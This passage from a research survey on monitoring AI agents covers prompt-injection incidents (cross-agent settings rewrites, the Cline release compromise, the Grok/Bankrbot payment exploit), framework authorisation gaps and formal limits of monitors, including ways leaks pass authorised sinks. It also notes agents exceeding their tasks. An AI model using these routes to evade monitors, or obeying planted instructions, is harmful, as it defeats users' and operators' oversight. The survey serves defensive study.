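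The handoff takes place through a file, without any message between the two assistants, and possibly days after Copilot read the planted text. Copilot can write many project files without asking, so the developer does not approve the handoff. Experiments by He and colleagues used a similar route through configuration, but within a single harness, whereas the two tools here come from different companies. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, noted that assistants had by then restricted changes to their own settings, but that running a second assistant undid this protection. Rehberger reports no victims. Microsoft did not consider his demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix, but said it might look into better safeguards.

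The weakness was still there six months later. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex. Each generally refused to weaken its own settings but was willing to rewrite the other's. Both refused when they could see the whole plan in one place, and complied when each saw only the part about the other. He et al. left open how much a subagent's obedience depends on missing context, and Kaplan's result suggests that it can matter a great deal, though he reports no success rates.

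The sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can change on the machine, often didn't help because they typically protected an agent's own settings but left the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's settings. Both products let administrators enforce central settings that project files cannot override, but someone has to configure each product separately.

### Attacks with real losses

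#### The unauthorised Cline release

The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. The agent could run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, and any GitHub user could start it by filing a report. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, a planted instruction could give an attacker control over Cline's releases. The agent shared temporary storage with the automated jobs that published new versions, so an attacker could tamper with that storage to steal the jobs' credentials.

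On 17 February, someone used a credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without users' consent. AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) records that Cline withdrew the release and revoked the credential the same day. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and said it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since one developer can download a package several times.

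The attacker used Cline's authority to publish software. Cline had intended the agent to sort reports, and nobody had approved letting it influence the release jobs, which were ordinary automation rather than agents. Cline closed the route for planted text by removing the vulnerable agent, but the stolen credential remained valid, so the attacker could still use it to publish.

The planted text is probably linked to the release, but according to the database the attacker only "reportedly" used prompt injection, and the attacker remains unidentified. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project.

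#### Grok and the payment bot

Grok, xAI's model, replies to posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is an agent that makes cryptocurrency transfers on instruction. On 4 May 2026, the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) recorded that an attacker had used a message in Morse code to make the two agents transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and that Bankrbot then carried it out as a payment order.

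The tokens came from a wallet that Bankr, the service behind the bot, had set up for Grok. Bankr's founder, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account alone controlled it. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could therefore spend the money. The attacker appears to have first expanded the wallet's transfer rights by sending it a digital token. About 80% of the funds have since been returned, and the rest is in dispute.

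Translating Morse code is a harmless request, so a monitor watching only Grok might not have flagged it. The harm arose because Bankrbot treated a public reply as an authorised order. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, an attacker's request similarly gained credibility by passing through a trusted agent. The details of the Bankrbot incident are less certain than those of the three demonstrations, because the OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary and CryptoSlate could not examine the original message, which had been deleted.

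#### What the five cases say about monitors

These cases show that planted text can lead to unauthorised use of authority in real products, and that attackers have profited from it at least once. They cannot provide a detection rate for monitors, because researchers publish the attacks that get through. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak e-mail, and ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests, but either safeguard may have stopped many simpler attempts that the disclosures would not show.

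### Missing checks in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on shared frameworks, so when a framework lacks a check, many products can lack it too. Two audits published in 2026 looked for such gaps.

#### Checks on individual calls

In June, Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. He assumed that an attacker already controlled the model's output and tested whether each framework would carry out the resulting tool call. To pass, a framework had to check the call's actual values against a fixed policy before running it, and block the call if the check failed or produced an error. The check had to be on by default.

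All three frameworks limit which tools an agent can use, but none passed. LlamaIndex checks that the requested tool exists, then runs it with whatever values the model supplied. LangChain lets developers add code that observes each call, but that code cannot reliably block calls. The Stripe toolkit can restrict an agent to certain types of action, but the amount and the customer still come from the model. In the invoice case, an attacker's account number would pass these default checks if it was in the right format.

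Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the gap by running LangChain with a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. For Stripe, he read the public code but did not examine the company's remote service. He presents the gaps as design choices that leave the check to developers, and does not claim that any of the products has a vulnerability.

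It is more realistic to assume that the model is compromised for some models than for others. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the unauthorised call as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Developers who choose a cheap model for high-volume work may therefore need the missing check most.

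#### Checks across a chain of agents

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, extended the question to systems in which agents delegate to each other. Their paper, dated 31 August, considers four threats:

- An agent misuses authority that it legitimately holds, as a confused deputy does.
- An attacker steals a credential and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
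- An attacker takes over a subagent that holds more authority than it needs.

Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from these. Three concern the chain of delegation: a record leading back to a person's approval, attenuation of authority at every handoff, and prompt revocation. Three concern credentials, which should be short-lived, change automatically and work only for the agent that received them. The last two are a tamper-evident log and authorisation decisions made outside the model.

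They applied these criteria to three frameworks and to the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| System | Method | Threats left open by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
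| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | 3 of 4, and 1 partly | 1 of 8, and 5 partly |

MCP did better mainly because it builds on OAuth, a common standard for granting access, which provides short-lived credentials. MCP also ties each credential to one server, which limits what a thief can do with it. But its rules don't require an agent to pass on less authority than it holds, so a subagent that follows them could still have far more access than its task requires.

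The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran the framework and Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion. The MCP scores depend more on judgement, and they differ from those in another table in the same paper on three of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi also report that a default system they built failed against all four threats, but it had none of the eight protections, so the result was inevitable. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides such protections.

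They also checked nine existing identity and delegation standards against their eight requirements and found that none met all eight. Several standards cover parts of the problem, but none explains how to combine them to give each subagent a narrower, short-lived credential that only that subagent can use and that software outside the model checks.

#### From defaults to deployed systems

Both audits describe the frameworks before a developer adds any protection. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add the missing checks themselves, so the audits don't show how many products in use are vulnerable.

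Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication, the step that establishes who is calling. All 119 servers it tested that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw. These figures don't show how many servers check individual calls, but a server that doesn't know who is calling cannot check what that caller is entitled to do.

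### Planted instructions on the public web

Incident reports don't show how often agents encounter planted text. Two studies tried to measure this using Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages.

Google published its study on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files. Google judged most of these to be simple experiments or pranks and found few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers have published.

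Detections in the malicious category, which covers attempts rather than successful attacks, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google thinks this shows growing interest among attackers, but it doesn't give the underlying counts in its post, and a rise from 100 to 132 would mean much less than one from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size.

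In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches using rules, grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The injections were concentrated on 285 hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits.

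About 81% of these injections came from the website operators, 18% were in material posted by contributors, such as job adverts, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. In a larger set that included results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. None of the ten most common called for a payment, an e-mail or a handoff to another agent, so most of what the study counted is not injected delegation.

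Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether they would obey the injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which can help a model tell a hidden comment from the main text. The models only had to summarise pages, so these rates don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

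In the phrase search, too, false alarms outnumbered the rare attacks. Only 43% of the 27,860 matches in the archive were real injections. A monitor that blocked every page containing a suspicious phrase would have stopped more harmless text, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, than planted instructions.

Both studies searched for known phrases, so they probably missed more carefully written attacks. The EchoLeak e-mail, for example, never mentioned an AI system and read like a message to an employee. Common Crawl also excludes private mailboxes, company tickets and most social media, where the EchoLeak, ServiceNow and Grok attacks took place. The studies show that people already plant instructions for AI systems on ordinary websites, but they can't show how often a company's agent will receive an invoice containing such instructions.

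## Formal models: what a monitor can compare and what it cannot decide

Every runtime flow monitor compares what an agent does with a reference, which is some account of what the agent should do. In the invoice case, the assistant's actions are easy to list: it opens a file, proposes a payment and starts the mail agent. The reference is harder to specify, because the user wrote only "Pay this invoice from our supplier and file it." Formal models differ mainly in where they get this reference, and a monitor has no basis for stopping an action that its reference allows.

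### Where the reference comes from

A monitor can compare an agent's actions with a written policy, a plan or the agent's past behaviour. In the policy-based design by Tran-Truong and colleagues, trusted software outside the model turns the user's task into a grant, which lists the data, operations and sinks the task may involve. The monitor checks each proposed action against this grant. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) records an agent's first actions as a baseline and measures how far later ones drift from it.

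Siu and colleagues start from the mandate itself, using one function to extract an objective from the user's prompt and another to determine whether each action serves it. They call these functions oracles because the functions specify what information a monitor would need, without implying that anyone can compute it exactly.

Policies written before the task tend to be broad, a plan has to be ready before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a baseline doesn't help with an unusual but legitimate task. A monitor should enforce the mandate itself, but users rarely state it in full. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to book a flight for under $250. She doesn't say whether the limit applies to the listed fare or the final charge, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies.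 If whoever writes the monitor's rules guesses wrong, even a monitor that works correctly will enforce the wrong limit.

The record of the run can be incomplete too. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual draft without tests, proposes four states for any event that a rule requires, such as the user's approval before a payment. The approval is "observed" if a valid record matches the rule, and "violated" if the records establish the contrary. If nothing matches, it is "unobserved" when every required source was working and "unknown" when one of them may have been down. Even "unobserved" does not prove that the user never approved. A monitor that blocks payments when approval is "unknown" stops legitimate ones whenever a log fails, but a monitor that allows them gives attackers a reason to disrupt the log.

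### Seven classes of divergence

Researchers use many names for the possible mismatches. The grouping below combines ideas from the papers in this section and the earlier work on instruction levels, and no single paper uses it. $M$ stands for the mandate. One action can meet several conditions at once.

| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | $\text{presented level}(x) > \text{origin level}(x)$ | The harness presents text $x$ at a higher instruction level than it came from |
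| Scope | $\text{tool}(a) \notin \text{tools}(M)$ | Action $a$ uses a tool or permission outside the mandate |
| Argument | $\text{trust}(v) < \text{required trust}(k)$ | A protected field $k$, such as a payee, takes its value $v$ from a source with too little trust |
| Delegation | $\text{recipient} \notin \text{recipients}(M)$, or $\text{child authority} \not\subseteq \text{parent authority}$, or $\text{time of use} > \text{time of revocation}$ | The work goes to an unexpected agent, the delegate gets more authority than its delegator has, or it acts after the permission has ended |
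| Data flow | $\text{labels}(v) \not\subseteq \text{allowed labels}(s)$ | Secret data $v$ goes to a sink $s$ that may not receive it |
| Purpose | $\text{serves}(a, \text{task}) = 0$ | The action has no connection with the user's task |
| Order | $\text{time of action} < \text{time of approval}$, or no approval | The agent acts before someone has approved the action |

The source class includes the escalation attacks that He and colleagues describe. It also includes authority promotion, Wu and colleagues' term for when an agent saves untrusted text to memory and later treats it as an instruction from the user.

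The attenuation and revocation conditions come from Tran-Truong and colleagues. Their monitor creates a child grant $c$ from a parent grant $p$ only if the child's purpose is within the parent's and

$$L_c \subseteq L_p, \quad O_c \subseteq O_p, \quad S_c \subseteq S_p, \quad d_c < d_p$$

where $L$ is the set of data labels, $O$ the operations, $S$ the sinks, and $d$ the number of further times the authority may be passed on. In the contract example, the monitor would refuse to create a grant that let the formatting worker reach the outside web address, because the parent grant does not include that address. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it, so the worker loses its access when the user cancels the job.

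Most of the seven conditions compare sets, ranks or times, so ordinary code can evaluate them if the harness keeps the records. The purpose condition requires judgement. Tran-Truong and colleagues' grants record purpose as a text string such as "contract.summarize/format", so their monitor can check the purpose the agent declares but not whether the action serves that purpose. Siu and colleagues suggest using formal rules or a second language model to make that judgement.

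A purpose check can also catch an agent's own overreach. In Siu and colleagues' example, a cooking assistant is asked only to order ingredients but also adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends one.

### How labels spread through a run

For the argument and data-flow checks, a monitor has to know where a value came from even after the agent has rewritten it. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, tracks this with a graph that links each tool call to its inputs and outputs. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Descriptions rank lowest because whoever runs a tool server can rewrite them. The trust of a call $c$ is the lowest level among all the data that led to it:

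$$\text{MinTrust}(c) = \min_{u \in \text{Ancestors}(c)} \text{trust}(u)$$

Suppose an agent reads an untrusted e-mail asking for a $50,000 transfer, passes it to a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department. A check that goes back only one step finds a summary produced by an approved tool. The graph traces the message back to the original e-mail, so it counts as untrusted. By default, Chinaei's monitor requires at least the trust level of trusted tool output, so it blocks the message.

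Labels can also apply to individual fields. In a contact record, the name may be trusted even though an outsider supplied the e-mail address. The agent can then use the name in a greeting but cannot send anything to the address.

Secrecy labels accumulate, because a text that draws on two confidential sources must carry the restrictions of both. Siu and colleagues collect all the origins of a value and require permission for data from each origin to reach each destination. If the mail agent writes a summary based on the mailbox and the invoice, the recipient must be allowed to see material from both.

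It is hard to know which data led to a call. Chinaei's software receives a list of input items with each call, so something else has to compile that list. If the list includes everything the model has read, one untrusted web page makes every later call untrusted, and the agent can do very little. If it includes only the values that appear in the arguments, the page can still influence which of two trusted suppliers the agent pays, and the list won't show it. Language models provide no reliable record of which inputs influenced an output, so any label on that output is partly a guess.

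### The invoice under all seven checks

Suppose the mandate covers reading the invoice, making one payment and filing the document. Payments need the user's approval, but e-mails do not. Payee accounts and e-mail recipients are protected fields, the mailbox is private, and the assistant has no mail permissions of its own. The table compares a genuine invoice, the invoice with the planted paragraph, and an invoice with a false account number but no planted paragraph.

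| Class | Honest invoice | Planted paragraph | False account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Silent | Fires if the harness gives the mail agent its task as a user message | Silent |
| Scope | Silent | Fires when the mail agent searches the mailbox | Silent |
| Argument | Fires, because the account number comes from the invoice | Fires on the account number and on the forwarding address | Fires, because the account number comes from the invoice |
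| Delegation | Silent | Fires at the handoff, because the mail agent has permissions the assistant lacks | Silent |
| Data flow | Silent | Fires when the mail agent sends private mail outside | Silent |
| Purpose | Silent | Should fire at the handoff, unless the judge believes the paragraph's claim that forwarding is part of processing | Silent |
| Order | Silent if the user approves the payment first | Silent if the user approves the payment first, since e-mails need no approval | Silent if the user approves the payment first |

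The planted paragraph can trigger six of the seven checks, but several depend on how the operator configured the system. The delegation check raises no alert if the operator gave the assistant a general grant to use mail and listed the mail agent as an expected recipient. The scope check also raises no alert if it uses the operator's list of tools instead of the mandate. The data-flow check misses the leak if the policy allows the supplier's addresses to receive correspondence and the attacker controls one of them.

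Strict attenuation can also block legitimate delegation. Many systems have a coordinating agent that has few tools and hands work to specialists that have them. To keep this arrangement, a developer can give the coordinator permissions to pass on without giving it the tools to use them.

The columns for the honest invoice and the false account number are identical. No combination of these checks can distinguish the two, because the run doesn't show which account belongs to the supplier. The monitor needs a trusted record from elsewhere, such as the account number from earlier, verified payments, so that the argument check can fire only when the numbers differ. Without such a record, the operator has to block every invoice or ask the user each time, and asking helps only if the user has something to compare the number with.

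### Comparison with a reference agent

Dongol makes this limit precise by comparing the real agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor and reads the invoice as data, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it do only what the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs but possibly a different invoice.

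In Dongol's example, an agent has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest e-mail. If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, the payment passes the test, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the payee field had named Mallory. If the instruction is to pay Mallory an additional £1,000, that payment fails, because no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice. If the instruction is to delete Bob's e-mail afterwards, the deletion also fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything in this task.

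For a run $\tau$, let $T(\tau)$ be its list of trusted inputs, and let $TE(\tau)$ be the list of its trusted inputs and effects in the order they occurred. An effect is an action such as a payment or a sent message. For any two runs $\tau$ and $\tau'$ of the real agent, relative integrity requires that

$$T(\tau) = T(\tau') \;\text{and}\; TE(\tau) \neq TE(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; TE(\hat{\tau}) = TE(\tau) \;\text{for some reference run } \hat{\tau}$$

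where the reference run starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. The left-hand side picks out runs in which something other than the trusted inputs changed the agent's behaviour, which is normally the attacker's text. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice says therefore passes. It has a bug, but the attacker did not cause it.

Recording inputs and effects in a single sequence lets the test detect changes of order. Suppose the agent normally pays and then reads a message from the user saying "cancel". If an attacker delays the payment until after the agent reads that message, the inputs and the payment stay the same, so a test that compared only effects would miss the attack. But the combined sequence changes, and a reference agent that honours cancellations cannot reproduce it.

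Relative integrity covers actions, so it can miss leaks. In Dongol's model, EchoLeak passes this test because an honest e-mail could have made Copilot request the same image. EchoLeak fails a companion test, relative security, which requires that the reference agent could leak the same secret.

An attack can pass both tests and still do harm. Dongol describes a support desk where a model decides whether a customer's e-mail contains the right credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me", the model accepts the claim, and the desk replies with the customer's order details. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer would get the same reply. Relative security holds because the reference desk's replies already reveal whether a credential is correct. However, the attacker can use the same e-mail for every customer, which would not work at the reference desk. The attack fails a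 third test, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The desk can fix this by comparing credentials in ordinary code.

The tests also distinguish two kinds of approval that may look similar to a user. If the user approves the use of a tool, an injection can use that approval to send its own message, and all three tests fail. All three pass when the user approves one exact call, provided the model eventually stops obeying the injection.

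Dongol also models an AgentDojo bill that contains an instruction to make an additional payment to the attacker. Removing the payment tool as soon as the agent reads the bill satisfies all three tests, but the agent can no longer pay the bill. Restricting payments to a list of approved payees lets the agent pay the bill and stops the payment to the benchmark's attacker, but it would not stop a second payment to somebody on the list.

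Dongol checked these results with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, so mathematical errors are unlikely. It is less clear how well the models fit deployed agents. They assume that a planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, but an agent like Codex often decides its next step from what it has just read. The reference agent is a standard for judging a design, and does not run beside the real agent as a monitor. An attack that works equally well on the reference agent does not count as a failure, so the false account number is not caught here either.

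### One delegation, many causal chains

To check delegation or order, a monitor has to know which actions belong to which delegation. Ordinary logs record causation instead. They group events into traces, each containing a request and the calls that followed from it. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that the two structures can come apart, which they call authority–causality divergence. A causal component is a set of events that the log links together. If $\text{Comp}(d)$ is the set of components containing events from delegation $d$, divergence occurs when

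$$|\text{Comp}(d)| > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \text{del}(e_1) \neq \text{del}(e_2) \;\text{for two events in one component}$$

where $\text{del}(e)$ is the delegation under which event $e$ took place. If the payment service is down and the assistant retries an hour later in a new trace, the user's one delegation covers two components. If the assistant starts the mail agent during the payment run, one component contains two delegations: the user's to the assistant and the assistant's to the mail agent.

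This kind of divergence does not indicate an attack. In synthetic workloads that Mishra and Sharad designed to include overlapping tasks and retries, the median delegation covered 35 components in one workflow, 55 in another and one in the third. A monitor would be useless if it treated every such case as suspicious. If it treated each trace as a separate task, it would capture only fragments of what a delegation did.

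The missing information cannot be recovered later. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent that reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft and writes a report, with each event in its own trace. Grouping these events by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five. The log is consistent with all three. Their proof generalises the point: if no field records the delegation, different assignments of events to delegations can produce exactly the same log. (The six-event example they print with the proof does not illustrate this, because sorting its events by tool or by trace gives the same two groups, but the proof does not need it.)

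Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each call when it is made, along with a link to the parent delegation. As long as no call bypassed the gateway, an investigator could then retrieve everything done under the invoice task, including the mail agent's work. The forwarded correspondence would appear under the user's delegation, because the mail agent did act under it. Mishra and Sharad stress that such a record attributes actions without showing whether anyone intended them.

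The record can also show an agent's activity expanding without a new grant. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. A detector could flag the pay table as a new, more sensitive kind of resource, accessed without further approval. An injection could have caused this, but so could a loosely worded request or an agent that does more than it was asked to do.

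### Deviations of the whole run

A series of acceptable steps can produce an unacceptable result. Wu and colleagues continue Alice's story with three agents. The first chooses an 8:00 a.m. flight and the second selects an economy ticket listed at $235, both as she wanted. The third adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking her budget, so Alice pays $263, which is over her $250 limit.

Fernandez gives a general argument. Let $A_0$ be the set of runs that are consistent with what the user authorised at the start. A monitor $g$ examines actions one at a time and outputs 1 if any of them breaks a rule. Suppose there are two runs such that

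$$g(\tau_1) = g(\tau_2) = 0, \qquad \tau_1 \in A_0, \qquad \tau_2 \notin A_0$$

The monitor gives the same output for both runs, so no analysis of that output can show which run stayed within the authorisation. Changing how alarms are scored does not help, because the monitor raises no alarms in either run.

Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that takes 300 steps. Between the first 50 steps and the last 50, the share of low-risk reads and queries falls from 72% to 26%, and the share of medium-risk writes and messages rises from 20% to 70%. The rule-based monitor raises no alarm, but it couldn't have raised one, because the agent has no access to either of the two forbidden operations and never comes near the limit on delegation depth. The simulation is not evidence of how often real monitors miss such drift.

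The argument applies only when the authorisation includes some property of the whole run and the monitor examines each action in isolation. If the user's only condition is that the agent must never call the delete tool, checking one call at a time is enough. Fernandez's claim that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of examines actions in isolation is too strong. Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor records revocations, so it can block a call that it would have allowed a minute earlier. Chinaei's graph stores the history of each value, and some of the monitors in Dongol's catalogue limit the number of calls. A monitor that added the fees to Alice's fare before the booking would have stopped it.

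Using history therefore removes the impossibility, but someone still has to specify which total or pattern the monitor should check. Fernandez's remedy is to measure how far the mix of actions has moved from the baseline. In his experiments, this method detected drift between 9 and 258 steps after the drift began. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that runs for weeks, but the invoice attack takes only a few calls.

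### Leaks through an authorised sink

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a monitor with a perfect history can still miss a leak if it doesn't check what a message contains. Their monitor decides whether to allow an action based on who is acting, the declared purpose, the data labels, the operation, the sink and the chain of grants, but it doesn't examine the content or amount of data. If a grant authorises a sink that outsiders can read, then in some run the monitor will allow a secret to be sent through that sink.

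The proof is short. Take a harmless message $m$ that the monitor allows, and replace its text with a secret $m'$ while keeping everything else the same. If $D$ is the monitor's decision and $z$ stands for all the information it uses, then

$$D(z, m) = D(z) = D(z, m') = \text{allow}$$

An agent that reviews code for a public project, for example, has to post comments that anyone can read. If it knows about an unpublished security flaw, it can describe the flaw in a comment. In the invoice case, the supplier can read the payment reference, so planted text could include an instruction to put private information there.

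The limit depends on the condition "keeping everything else the same". If the secret has a different label from the harmless message, and the label survives rewriting, then $z$ changes and the monitor can refuse. A "private mailbox" label, for example, would keep mailbox text out of the payment reference. The limit applies in full when an agent can remove or misstate the label, or when the sink is cleared for it, as with the code reviewer. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, the leaks that got past the monitor went through sinks cleared in this way.

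They recommend adding a content check at sinks that outsiders can read, or requiring a trusted party to declassify the data by explicitly approving its release. A filter that looks for known secrets may miss a paraphrase, and a strict one will block honest messages that need the same information. Declassification is more reliable but requires someone to make the decision.

### What an agent learns from a refusal

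A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose planted text leads an agent to request an employee's salary record and the monitor refuses. The agent receives no data from the record, but the refusal may reveal that the record exists and is protected. If the agent then mentions this in an e-mail to an outsider, ordinary data tracking doesn't detect the leak, because no value from the record reached the e-mail. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. A series of refused requests can reveal more, such as which of a company's files are protected.

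Chinaei solves this by recording the refusal as an event in the graph and linking it to the agent's next call. The monitor then blocks any call it can trace back to a refusal through such a link. The monitor cannot determine whether the refusal influenced the call, so it treats the call as influenced. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls.

The rule may restrict the agent more than that suggests. As published, it blocks the next call after a refusal, whatever the call contains. Read literally, it also counts that block as a refusal, so every later call is blocked and the agent can never act again. A usable version would need an exception, for instance by applying the rule only to calls that send data outside. But a rule that covers only the next call can miss an agent that remembers the refusal and mentions it several unrelated calls later.

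Less informative refusals would also help, since an agent learns little if protected and missing files produce the same message. But an agent that knows why a request failed can look for a permitted alternative or ask the user for consent. Tran-Truong and colleagues want to use the reasons for refusals this way, and note that the feedback must not reveal sensitive labels to untrusted agents.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a file

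Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as the installation steps in a downloaded file. In Siu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe includes the instruction "Bake at 350°F". An instruction on the same page to e-mail the user's data would have the same origin but would not serve the task.

Their formal definition of a secure action handles this with an either/or clause. For every source $s$ of an instruction that led to action $a$,

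$$s \in S_{\text{auth}} \quad \text{or} \quad H_a(a) = 1$$

where $S_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of authenticated sources and $H_a(a) = 1$ means that the action serves the user's objective. The baking instruction passes on the second condition, and the e-mail instruction fails both.

However, the source check in this clause never blocks anything on its own. The full definition separately requires $H_a(a) = 1$ for every action, and whenever that holds, the either/or clause is automatically true. This conflicts with another of Siu and colleagues' examples, in which a recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card for the ingredients. They call this a violation even though buying the ingredients serves the task, but their formula allows it. To catch it, a monitor has to examine the argument as well as the action, because the user asked for the purchase but did not let the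 website choose the card.

Computer security has a term for deliberately raising the trust of untrusted data: endorsement. Wu and colleagues hold that text carries the user's authority only if it comes from the user or the user explicitly endorses it. The formal models offer several ways to do so:

- The user can endorse the whole file. This is simple, but a planted line then has the same authority as the rest.
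- The system can accept any instruction that serves the task, as in Siu and colleagues' clause. Security then depends on the judge's accuracy.
- A developer can mark certain fields as trusted, as Chinaei's graph allows. This suits an account number that someone has verified, but not a page of written instructions.
- The user can approve each exact call. Dongol's results favour this option, but a long set of instructions would produce a long series of approval requests.

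The agent itself must not be able to give the endorsement. When it copies a line from a file into its plan, its memory or a subagent's task, it can give that line the user's authority without the user knowing, which is how the escalation attacks worked.

Dongol's comparison does not settle this case. The reference agent never obeys untrusted text, so it would not follow the recipe, and every step the user wanted could count as a violation. A designer could avoid this by treating the file as trusted, but then the test would no longer count a planted line in it as an attack.

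A workable compromise is to let the agent follow the file's instructions within the user's existing grant, but not let the file expand that grant. For a software project's setup instructions, the grant might cover installing packages and writing to the project's folder, but not reading passwords or changing other agents' settings. "Pay this invoice" would let the document supply an amount and an account number for one payment, but not add a mail agent. The remaining risk is an attack that stays within the grant. A planted setup step that installs a malicious package uses the same permission as the legitimate steps, and a payment to a false account number uses the same permission as a legitimate payment.

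## Replayed recordings: how often general rules catch attacks and stop honest work

The formal models describe what a monitor can compare, but not how often it would catch attacks or stop honest work. Measuring those rates requires running a monitor on what agents actually did. Kekatos and colleagues took logs of agents' tool calls published by AgentDojo and other benchmarks and passed them through a monitor, without starting an agent or a language model. Every rule was tested on exactly the same behaviour, so any difference in the results comes from the rules and not from a model's randomness.

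### Rules about earlier events

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. A rule can refer to a particular payee or file ("first-order") and set a time limit ("metric"). They checked the rules with MonPoly, an existing program that compares a log with a formula.

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) illustrates the program with a bank that limits each customer's withdrawals to $10,000 in any 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. A check that examined one withdrawal at a time would miss the violation, but MonPoly outputs her name and the $12,000 total.

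The agent rules are simpler. All five allow a risky action only if an approval came first, and they cover these kinds of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data outside
- changing a device or a configuration

The rule for deletions is

$$\square\,\forall a.\;\bigl(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

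where $\square$ means "at every moment", $\forall a$ means "for every $a$" and $\blacklozenge$ means "now or at some earlier moment". In plain words, whenever the agent destroys something, someone must already have approved it. MonPoly searches for the opposite, a moment at which

$$\text{destructive}(a) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)$$

and raises an alarm when it finds one.

### From tool calls to events

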